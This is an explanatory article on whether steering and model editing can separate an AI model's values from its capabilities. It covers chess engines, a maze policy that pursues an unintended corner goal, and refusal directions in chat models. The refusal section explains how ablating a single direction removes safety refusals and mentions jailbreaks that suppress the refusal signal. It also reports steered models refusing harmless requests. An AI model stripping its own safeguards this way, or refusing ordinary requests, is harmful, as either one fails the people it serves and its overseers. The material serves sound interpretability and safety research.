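# Separating values from capabilities in AI models: what steering and model editing can and cannot swap out

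## What it would mean for values to be a separate part

Steering and model editing change how a trained AI model behaves without retraining it from scratch. Steering changes a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Model editing changes its weights, the numbers set during training that it applies to every input. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments in which steering made language models more truthful or less prone to flattery with little loss on general tests of knowledge. Results like these raise the question of whether a developer could replace a model's values without changing its abilities.

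A capability is anything a model can do, for any purpose, such as solving an equation or writing fluent French. Value-related behaviour is behaviour that shows what a model favours, avoids or puts first, such as refusing a request or ranking honesty above kindness. The term does not imply that the model holds values as people do.

### A program with the separation built in

A conventional chess engine combines a search procedure with an evaluation function. The search works through possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those. The evaluation function scores the position at the end of each line, and the search picks the move that leads to the best score the opponent cannot prevent. In the engine Stockfish, the evaluation function can be replaced while the search stays the same. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the developers added an evaluation computed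 by a neural network but kept the older handwritten one, with a single setting to switch between them. In 60,000 test games, the neural version won 24,193 and lost 8,543.

Daniel José Queraltó, who wrote the engine Andscacs, went further and inverted its evaluation without any new training, so that the program picked the moves it would normally rate worst. In the forum thread *Absolute ELO scale*, Kai Laskos reported 1,000 games between this program and one that chose legal moves at random. The inverted engine won none, lost 812 and drew 188.

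Even here, goal and ability are not fully separate, because the evaluation function holds a good deal of chess knowledge. Andscacs used about 200 evaluation features, tuned on 750,000 positions partly to match Stockfish's evaluations, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Stockfish's neural evaluation was trained on scores produced by searching millions of positions, so it contains some information from search. Deleting the evaluation function would remove the engine's standard of success and much of its chess knowledge.

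Losing on purpose is also a skill of its own. H. G. Muller, writing in Birchfield's thread *A Stockfish that tries to lose every game of chess* (2021), called it a common misconception that playing for the opposite goal requires a negated evaluation. A player who wants to lose should first win material, strip the opponent nearly bare and then force the opponent to give checkmate. Uri Blass posted a game in which White did this against an opponent that moved at random, and was checkmated on move 65. Queraltó's program was easy to switch to the goal of losing, but it did not fully gain the skill to do so. It had no such plan, and searching further ahead barely helped. It lost 3,162 of 4,000 games when it looked one move ahead and 3,218 when it looked seven ahead. A likely reason is that the flipped search assumes the opponent is also trying to lose, but the opponent was moving at random.

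### Why the orthogonality thesis does not settle the matter

The best-known argument that goals and abilities are independent comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). In *The Superintelligent Will*, he defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. A very intelligent system might do nothing but count the grains of sand on one island, because the search for a good plan works the same way whatever the plan is for. *Arguing orthogonality published form* defends a narrower version, in which superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, and people who could build human-level AI could give it a very broad range of goals.

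Both are claims that, for every goal, a capable agent with that goal is possible. Whether a particular trained network holds its goal in a part that someone could replace is a different question. A story can be told in almost any language, but a printed novel doesn't keep its plot and its language on separate pages. Similarly, two networks with opposite goals could each have goal and skill mixed through all their weights. The thesis would still be true in that case, because a developer could train a third network from scratch with a third goal.

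Bostrom allows for this in a footnote to the thesis, warning that giving a system a chosen goal can be logically possible without being easy in practice, even for someone who knows how to build the intelligence. He also suggests that an agent may only count as having motivations if these are "functionally integrated" with its decision processes. That kind of integration could make it harder to swap one set of motivations cleanly for another.

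### How a language model computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total that every layer of the network reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced this way of looking at the computation. Leaving aside some rescaling between steps, the vector at any depth is a plain sum:

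residual stream = token embedding + outputs of all attention and MLP blocks so far

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that attention heads bring in information from the residual streams of earlier tokens, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) operates only on the current token's stream. An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, each with input weights that determine which patterns in the stream activate it. Each neuron also has output weights, which determine what it writes back to the stream, according to *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025). After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, and repeats the process.

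Developers set a model's weights in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token in a very large body of text. In post-training, they adjust them further to produce the behaviour they want from an assistant. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model toward answers that the second scores highly. Ostermann and colleagues note that this often changes behaviour globally. Neither stage reserves a set of weights for goals. Stockfish's programmers separated search from evaluation themselves, but any such separation in a transformer would be a by-product of training, and researchers would have to look for it. A proposal to find the search process inside a trained network and point it at a new goal can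 work only if researchers find such a process there.

### Features as directions

If a residual stream has 4,000 numbers, each activation is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A direction is a line through that space along which some property varies, such as how positive a text is. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode many such properties as directions. One reason to expect this is that blocks take in the stream through weighted sums and write to it by addition, so a later block can easily read what an earlier one wrote along a fixed direction. Experiments also support the hypothesis. In 2017 researchers found a single "sentiment neuron" in a text-generating network and could make the output positive or negative by fixing the neuron's activation.

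How far the idea extends is less certain. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all are. Steering requires only that the target property be approximately a direction. Networks also appear to pack many features into shared dimensions, a condition called superposition, which complicates steering. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from a limited set of examples may pick up other factors that occur alongside the target. For example, if the honest answers in a dataset also tend to be longer, the "honesty" direction will partly represent length.

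### Finding, adding and removing a direction

Suppose researchers run a model on inputs where a behaviour occurs and on inputs where it does not, and record the activation h at one layer each time. The difference-in-means direction is the mean activation with the behaviour minus the mean without it:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

To steer, they add a multiple α of this direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

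To ablate the direction, they subtract whatever part of h lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

Here v̂ is v divided by its length, and the dot product h·v̂ measures how far h extends in that direction. An editor can also make the removal permanent by changing the weights that write to the stream.

In a toy network with only two numbers in its activations, flattering answers might average (4, 5) and plain answers (1, 1). The difference is v = (3, 4), which has length 5, so v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A new input produces h = (2, 1), which extends 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 units along v̂. Steering with α = 1 moves h to (5, 5), which extends 7 units. Ablation instead moves h to (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which extends zero units. This is below the average for plain answers, which is 1.4 units.

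Suppose that the second number also measures how formal the text is. Steering then unintentionally raised formality from 1 to 5, and ablation unintentionally cut it to −0.6. This is the simplest form of entanglement, in which the directions for two properties are not at right angles, so moving along one also means moving partly along the other. Thousands of dimensions leave more room for right angles than two do, but the directions in real models are rarely at exact right angles.

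### Reading a property and controlling it

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's activations, usually by computing a score w·h from the activation vector h and some direction w. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model's behaviour may not depend on it. The direction that best detects a property may also be a poor choice for steering.

In the toy network, the best linear detector, w, can point in a different direction from v, the average difference between the groups of answers. If the first number varies little within each group (variance 1) and the second varies a lot (variance 16), independently of each other, the best detector divides each component of v by the variance of the corresponding number. This gives a w proportional to (3, 0.25), about 48 degrees away from v. The groups are 3.2 standard deviations apart along w and only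 1.5 along v. The detector gives little weight to the second number because it is noisy, even though the groups' averages differ more in that number than in the first.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this gap in three language models of 8 to 12 billion weights. They built a series of directions running from a detector of this kind to the difference in means, and compared them at an equal side effect, measured as the average shift in the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated sentences. The best probes ranked a random example with the property above one without it 96–98% of the time, against 60–89% for the difference in means. But when used to steer truthfulness, the best probe moved the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as far as the difference in means did. On sentiment it steered about as well, though the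 strongest steering directions were still closer to the difference in means.

### Five tests

The claim that a value is a separate part of a network breaks down into five claims that experiments can check.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Located | A component tracks the behaviour on inputs that played no part in finding it | Nothing smaller than the whole network tracks it, or the component tracks topic or wording instead |
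| Necessary | The behaviour goes when researchers remove the component | The behaviour continues because other parts also produce it |
| Sufficient | Adding the component produces the behaviour where it was absent | Nothing happens, or any push of the same size does as much |
| Specific | Abilities and other value-related behaviour stay as they were | Test scores fall, or other priorities shift too |
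| Portable | The component works in a different model, with at most a general translation between the two | Researchers have to find it afresh in each model |

A probe is relevant only to the first test. Removal can mislead on its own. Taking the fuse out of a lamp turns off the light, but the fuse doesn't determine the light's colour.

A test of sufficiency needs a control, because any disturbance may change a network's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models toward "unknown" on factual questions. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, the share that became an admission of not knowing rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so disturbance alone does not explain the gains. Among wrong answers that the models repeated consistently, steering toward "unknown" raised the share by only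 5, 4 and 2 points, so the direction was sufficient for some errors but did little for these.

Specificity is the hardest of the five to establish because an intervention could have changed any number of other things. Testing the model on unrelated sentences is convenient, but two interventions that disturb its results on them equally may still damage a particular task by different amounts. The chess engine would also have trouble passing a test of specificity, because its evaluation function contains so much knowledge about chess.

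A direction from one model has to be translated before it can be used in another, because the two models' activation spaces can differ in size and always differ in what their axes stand for. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between their models on neutral text and used them to transfer the truthfulness and sentiment directions. The transferred directions had 44–93% of the steering effect of the receiving model's own directions. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker had defined 80% as strong sharing and anything under 50% as weak, and most pairs of models fell between those thresholds.

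## Redirecting a maze-solving network to a new goal

Programmers who build a chess engine know where its search and its goal are because they wrote both. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposed finding the search and the goal inside a trained AI system and connecting them differently. He summarized the proposal as "Just Retarget the Search".

### The proposal

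The first step is to find the system's internal concept for the goal the developers want it to pursue, such as what the user intends. The second is to find its general-purpose search, a process that can take in many goals and return a plan for each, much as route-planning software accepts any destination. The developers then make the concept the goal of the search, either by rewiring the network or by setting the search's input directly.

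This assumes that the system has formed a concept that matches the developers' target and that training has produced a search that accepts different goals. Wentworth expects such a search partly because it helps break problems into smaller ones. For example, a system planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle can use the same search to plan the leg from Los Angeles to Sacramento.

If both assumptions hold, retargeting would remove the inner alignment problem, in which a system learns a goal other than the one its developers intended. Developers would still have to choose a good target. Wentworth thought they would probably have to build it from the system's own concepts, and that "user intention" would be easier to express this way than "human values". They might also have to retarget the system repeatedly during training, to keep a half-formed search from settling on another goal. Even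 so, Wentworth didn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

### Is there a search to retarget?

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted the second assumption because search takes a lot of computation and training favours shortcuts that take less. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ calculations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the skill lies in coming up with those plans, so changing how the model ranks them may have little effect.

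Wentworth replied that the shortcuts needn't be tied to one goal. Someone solving a maze can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide, and this works for any start and exit. Shah agreed that a trained network could work this way, but still expected real systems to be tuned to the tasks they trained on and to rely little on search.

They also disagreed about people. Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human's search, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it was basically possible, since an employer can give the same person very different problems to solve. His example was a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas.

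Another commenter used Stockfish as a counterexample. If its goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible, its search would carry over, but its rules for recognising a winning position would be useless. The commenter expected specialised shortcuts to matter so much that a retargeted system could not compete with one trained for its goal. The inverted chess engine Andscacs, which was clumsy at losing, had a similar problem. A third commenter answered that a retargeted system might pursue human values inefficiently but still well enough, provided developers could retarget all the systems that mattered.

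### A network with two goals

The year after Wentworth's post, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, changed where a small trained network steered a mouse in a maze. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to reward. It has 3.5 million weights in 15 convolutional layers, which process an image region by region. At each step it receives an image of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying put.

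During training, the mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. Langosco's team then placed the cheese anywhere in the maze. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes passed it by and headed for the top-right corner. The network could still solve mazes, but it was using that skill to pursue a goal nobody had intended.

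The mouse's choice between the cheese and the corner was fairly predictable. Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the two split at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the corner or the fork.

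The cheese's straight-line distance from the fork affected the mouse's choice even after allowing for the number of steps. An efficient route planner would consider only the steps, so the network was responding at least partly to how near the cheese looked. In one pair of mazes described in the team's earlier post, the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner but refused a two-square detour for cheese farther from it.

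### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Together the channels hold 32,768 numbers. The team moved the cheese around and found 11 channels whose positive values moved with it.

To check whether these channels affected behaviour, the researchers ran the network on one maze while replacing the 11 channels' activations with their activations from a different maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and otherwise the mouse should behave as if the cheese had moved.

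Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at the fork 40% of the time. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement changed that move 11% of the time. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly by carrying the cheese's location, though they also carry other information.

A second measurement was less clear-cut. The team averaged the change in move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes:

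| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese's location mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels. But replacing these channels disturbed the network more than replacing the others did, even when the cheese was in the same place. The results were somewhat weaker than Mini and colleagues would expect if the channels carried only location. They suspected that they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse. An average over every square can also hide a few large changes at important forks.

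Peli Grietzer set one of the 11 channels, channel 55, to zero, which weakened cheese-seeking reliably but only slightly. Other channels still carried the cheese's location, so no single channel was necessary.

### Moving the target by hand

The researchers then changed one activation out of 32,768, without retraining the network. They chose a location in the maze and set the activation at the matching grid position in channel 55 to a large positive value. The mouse often went to that location and ignored the real cheese.

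To measure how well this worked, they took the cheese out of each maze and targeted every open square in turn. For each target, they multiplied the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest path and took the nth root, where n is the number of steps:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

This is a typical probability per step, so long and short paths can be compared. In 13 × 13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. The relative difference grows with path length because the probabilities multiply. If every step had exactly these probabilities, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without a wrong move 1.3% of the time in the first case and 2.6% in the second. It could still arrive after a detour, so these are not overall success rates.

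Some squares were very hard to target. The edits worked best for squares near the mouse's usual path from the bottom left to the top-right corner. For the largest mazes, a member of the team guessed that editing 11 activations would succeed about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. When the researchers swapped in activations from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually still went to the top right.

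Real cheese placed on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did. If the 11 channels had been the network's only means of seeking cheese, editing them should have worked about as well as moving the cheese. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had other cheese-seeking circuits they had not found. Leftover circuits are a serious problem for anyone trying to replace a goal, because they can keep pulling the system toward the old goal.

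The team also skipped a step of Wentworth's plan. They found and changed a representation of the target, but did not identify a search process that used it. In the earlier post, they wrote that they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network used any of these channels. Their success shows that part of the network's target can be changed, but it is weak evidence that the network contains a general-purpose search.

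### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team also steered the network with whole vectors of activations. To get a "cheese vector", they ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at the start both times, and took the difference in activations. They then subtracted this vector at every step as the mouse moved through the maze.

Subtracting the cheese vector made moves toward the cheese much less likely across 100 mazes. Using random numbers of a similar size instead made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so disturbance alone does not explain the effect. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more than before.

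Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one particular location. This would explain why adding the vector does nothing, since the network already detects the cheese there. It also predicts that a vector from one maze will work in another only if the cheese is in nearly the same place, and the team found that the cheese had to be within about two squares. In many mazes, though not all, the mouse behaved exactly as it did when there was no cheese. On this account, the vector mostly removes information about where the cheese is and leaves the tendency to seek cheese intact, so the mouse could go after the cheese again if someone moved it across the maze.

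In *Maze-solving agents*, Alex Turner (2023) made a "top-right vector" by opening a path in a maze so that the mouse could get closer to the extreme top-right corner, then subtracting the network's activations for the original maze from those for the new one. Adding this vector to the network's activations drew the mouse toward the corner, often in other mazes too, though a vector from a small maze could send the mouse to the middle of a large one. In one maze, half the vector had a minor effect, the full vector had a strong one, and five times the vector did little more. At twenty times, the mouse's choices broke down. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner could not explain why.

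When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, and the effects were roughly additive. This is good evidence that the network's two tendencies are partly separate. However, each vector works in only one direction, so the pair can weaken cheese-seeking and strengthen corner-seeking but not the reverse.

Langosco's team had trained 15 of these networks, each with a different area where the cheese could appear. Turner repeated the cheese-vector procedure on the others, and it worked on every one that ever went out of its way for cheese, apart from one ambiguous case. Turner computed a new vector for each network, so the results don't show whether a vector from one network works in another.

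### Redirecting a goal and installing a new one

A reader of the earlier post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the network's motivation, when it could simply be the network's belief about where the cheese is. A team member replied that changing where the network "thinks" the cheese is counts as part of redirecting its cheese-seeking, and that any motivation will turn out to consist of simple mechanical steps. The reader accepted that but doubted that editing beliefs would allow reliable control of a smarter system, which might change its plans unpredictably in response to a false belief. Turner agreed that retargeting was probably not practical for very advanced AI, and was more interested in learning how training produces motivations.

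The disagreement is partly about words, but sending the mouse to a new place differs in practice from giving it a new kind of goal. Suppose a developer wants a mouse that looks for dead ends. The developer could find a dead end and set the activation for that square, but would have to do so again in every new maze. The network would still be treating the square as if it held cheese, and the developer would be recognising the dead ends. To install the goal, the developer would have to get the network to recognise dead ends itself and seek them out, which none of the maze edits did.

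It may be easier to switch between goals that a network already has. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, studied a network trained to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order and then a gem. All four objects shared the same channels, which responded to each at a different strength. In a test maze with no locks, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time, and it could still find its way around.

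Other targets were harder to select. In the same layer, the best offset made the network collect the red key 52% of the time and the gem only 3%, though edits to earlier layers reached 75% and 50%. There was no good way to predict which object an offset would select. The offsets also pushed activations outside their normal range, so they may not work through the mechanism the network normally uses to choose.

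Some trained networks do plan ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. They used probes to find directions that represented the agent's plan, and added those directions to its activations. This could make the agent take a long route to the boxes when it would normally take a short one, which affected its behaviour over a whole episode. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), this kind of network also solves 4.7% more puzzles when it gets extra time to compute before its first move. So Shah's general doubt about search doesn't apply to every trained network. But the edit changed the agent's route, not its goal, which was still to get the boxes onto the marked squares.

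*Searching for Goals* (2025) tested Wentworth's idea in a game with more varied goals. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. Probes could predict the agent's likely goals about as well from the game state alone as from its activations, so the activations seemed to hold no additional record of a current goal. Steering along the probes' directions also failed to make the agent pursue other goals, but this is weaker evidence because probe directions can steer poorly.

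Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, while discouraging large changes to the weights. The researcher then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the agent to earn as much of the new reward as the retrained copy did.

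Most of the rewarded tasks were ones the agent had already learned in the normal game, and the rest were useful for exploring it, so the transplant may not have installed a new goal. The researcher thought the transplanted weights strengthened reflexes tied to particular goals. Training on coal, for example, may have made the agent more likely to mine coal when it was nearby. The researcher found no sign of long-range planning that could be redirected to a new goal, or of a shared set of weights that could encode any goal. Each goal had its own set of weights, and finding that set required training on the goal first. *Searching for Goals* suggests that this might matter less for agents built on language models, which may have already learned from their training text about almost any goal a developer could want.

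## Refusal of harmful requests as a direction

Language models have no obvious goal, so researchers have looked for narrower behaviours that suggest a value. They have studied refusal most closely. Developers train chat models to refuse requests that could lead to serious harm, and a model that does so seems to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.

### One direction in 13 models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model, the researchers found one direction in the residual stream that separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but largely stopped refusing when the researchers removed the direction. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests too. For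 example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction was therefore necessary and sufficient for refusal.

Removing the refusal direction was less effective in the Llama-2 models when they ran with their standard written safety instructions. In a second test, they gave harmful answers to only 4–23% of requests with the instructions, compared with 61–80% without them, so something else in those models could still prevent a harmful answer. The Qwen models showed no such difference.

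The researchers also checked what else the removal changed. They used MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, ARC, a set of school science questions, GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The changes for the largest model in each family, in percentage points, were:

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
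| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Only TruthfulQA scores fell consistently. Arditi and colleagues thought this made sense because the benchmark's questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss.

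Part of the loss on TruthfulQA came from the method used to estimate the refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used an optimization method to search for directions that control refusal with fewer side effects. Across seven models, removing these directions lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1.8–4.4 points, compared with 3.0–8.3 points for the difference-in-means directions. The loss was 40% smaller on average. An imprecise direction can therefore make two properties look more entangled in a specificity test than they are, although here the better directions still caused some loss.

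### Recognizing harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect, and cautioned that it might instead represent something like harm or danger. Their comparison could not distinguish these possibilities, because the harmful requests were also the ones the models refused.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models accepted and harmless requests that they refused. At the last token of the user's request, the activations for an accepted harmful request resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they resembled those for other accepted requests. The models seemed to encode harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the prompt.

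Zhao and colleagues then computed a direction for each. They report that the cosine between the two was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, which puts them about 84 degrees apart. But adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so they needed a test in which the two directions would have different effects.

In one test, the model read each request followed by a question about whether it could cause harm, and had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". If the refusal direction represented concern about harm, adding it should not have made the model deny that the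 bomb request could cause harm.

Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harm signal in place. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harm signal. In Qwen2, a classifier built on this signal correctly flagged 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text.

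Later work supports the separation between harmfulness and refusal, though the steering results are less secure. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found it in a multilingual model, where harm was easiest to read in the middle layers and the largest changes accompanying refusal came in the late ones. The cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was at most 0.10 in any layer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the steering test on two other models. Steering with the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none in a more careful test that compared it with a random direction of the same size.

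### An output habit or a value

An output habit is a tendency to give a certain kind of reply to a certain kind of cue. A value would affect a wider range of behaviour. A model that valued avoiding harm would refuse some requests, but it might also warn a user about a risk, suggest a safer plan or take more care when acting on its own. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues make refusal look more like a habit, because the refusal can disappear while the model still detects the harm.

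In the comments on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal, since refusing would mean declining to answer. One of the researchers agreed that the direction may only make the model produce words it learned to use when refusing. The researcher also left open whether language models represent the idea of declining to answer or only produce those words.

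The harmfulness direction is not obviously a value either. Recognizing harm is closer to a capability, since someone who wanted to cause harm would need it too. If these models value avoiding harm, the value would have to lie in how they use that recognition across many situations, which none of these experiments examined. Refusal can also fail at later points. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found that steering toward a compliant persona kept models from expressing a refusal they had already computed.

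Reblitz-Richardson tested whether removing refusal also affected a model's moral judgement. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, removal cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero, while accuracy on moral judgements went from 75% to 73%. OLMo-3's developers have released copies of the model from different stages of training, so Reblitz-Richardson could also see when each direction formed. The directions that carried moral content were almost complete by the end of pretraining, but the refusal direction then had only a weak precursor, with a cosine of 0.155 to its final form, so post-training had created most of it.

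Llama-3.1-8B behaved differently. Removing refusal there reduced accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. A second experiment pointed to a reason. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between paired requests, then repeated the swap using only the part that carried moral content, to see how much of the full effect this part could reproduce:

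| Model | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 66% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 85% |

Refusal in Llama seems to draw on much of what the model represents about right and wrong. In OLMo-3 it seems to depend mainly on a narrower harm signal. However, with only 42 pairs of requests, the gap between the two OLMo-3 figures could be due to chance. Describing refusal as a habit therefore fits OLMo-3 better than Llama. Removing refusal cleanly from one model also doesn't guarantee the same result in another.

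Developers might also change how closely a model's harmfulness and refusal directions are connected. *HARC* (2026) presents a fine-tuning method that couples them to make refusal harder for jailbreaks to suppress.

### Cones of directions

Wollschläger and colleagues disputed the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole regions of activation space in which every direction tested had some control over refusal. They called these regions concept cones. A cone starts from N basis directions at right angles to one another and contains every combination of them with no negative weights:

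r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one is positive

With two basis directions, the cone is the wedge between two perpendicular arrows. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As they added dimensions, more of the directions in the cone had only a weak effect, especially in smaller models.

Perpendicular directions can still belong to the same mechanism. When the researchers removed one direction, a second direction perpendicular to it also weakened in later layers, because those layers compute their output from the altered activations. The researchers therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either one left the strength of the other unchanged in every layer. They found several directions that nearly met this standard and still affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several at once had a larger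 effect than removing one, which is evidence that refusal depends on more than one mechanism.

However, the directions may differ greatly in their effect. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that one direction had most of the effect in Qwen 3 8B. Adding the second direction caused some refusals but soon turned the model's output into nonsense, and adding the next three did almost nothing. The researchers could not rule out a mistake in their implementation.

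### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons that have little to do with harm. A question may leave out necessary information, ask for something the model can't do, or assume that the model has a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, computing a direction for each. In Gemma, these directions were typically about 53–66 degrees apart (cosines of 0.4–0.6), and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

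Steering with them nevertheless had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues used 200 test requests, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of those it should refuse and half of those it should answer. In Gemma, every one of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. The two rates rose together as the steering became stronger, so steering made the model refuse more often without making it better at distinguishing the requests it should refuse.

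The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. The direction from requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it was an AI. The direction from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion, and some of the safety directions made it talk about harm or illegality.

To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation using a few features from a large set. In Gemma and Llama, they found a small core of features active across many kinds of refusal, and many others specific to one or a few kinds. Steering with a few of these features produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

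A simplified calculation shows how directions can differ and still have the same effect. Suppose that two categories have directions d₁ and d₂, each made of a shared part c and a part of its own:

d₁ = c + s₁

d₂ = c + s₂

If c, s₁ and s₂ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the cosine between d₁ and d₂ is 0.5, which is in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found. Adding either direction increases the shared part, c, by the same amount. If c determines whether the model refuses, adding either direction will cause the same number of refusals, and s₁ and s₂ will affect only the wording.

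Removal works differently. Take a request of the second kind, with an activation of d₂, and remove whatever part of it lies along d₁:

d₂ − ½d₁ = ½c + s₂ − ½s₁

Half of the shared part remains, so the model may still refuse. Similarly, when Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction, most safety refusals stopped, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing what the 11 categories had in common had a much broader effect.

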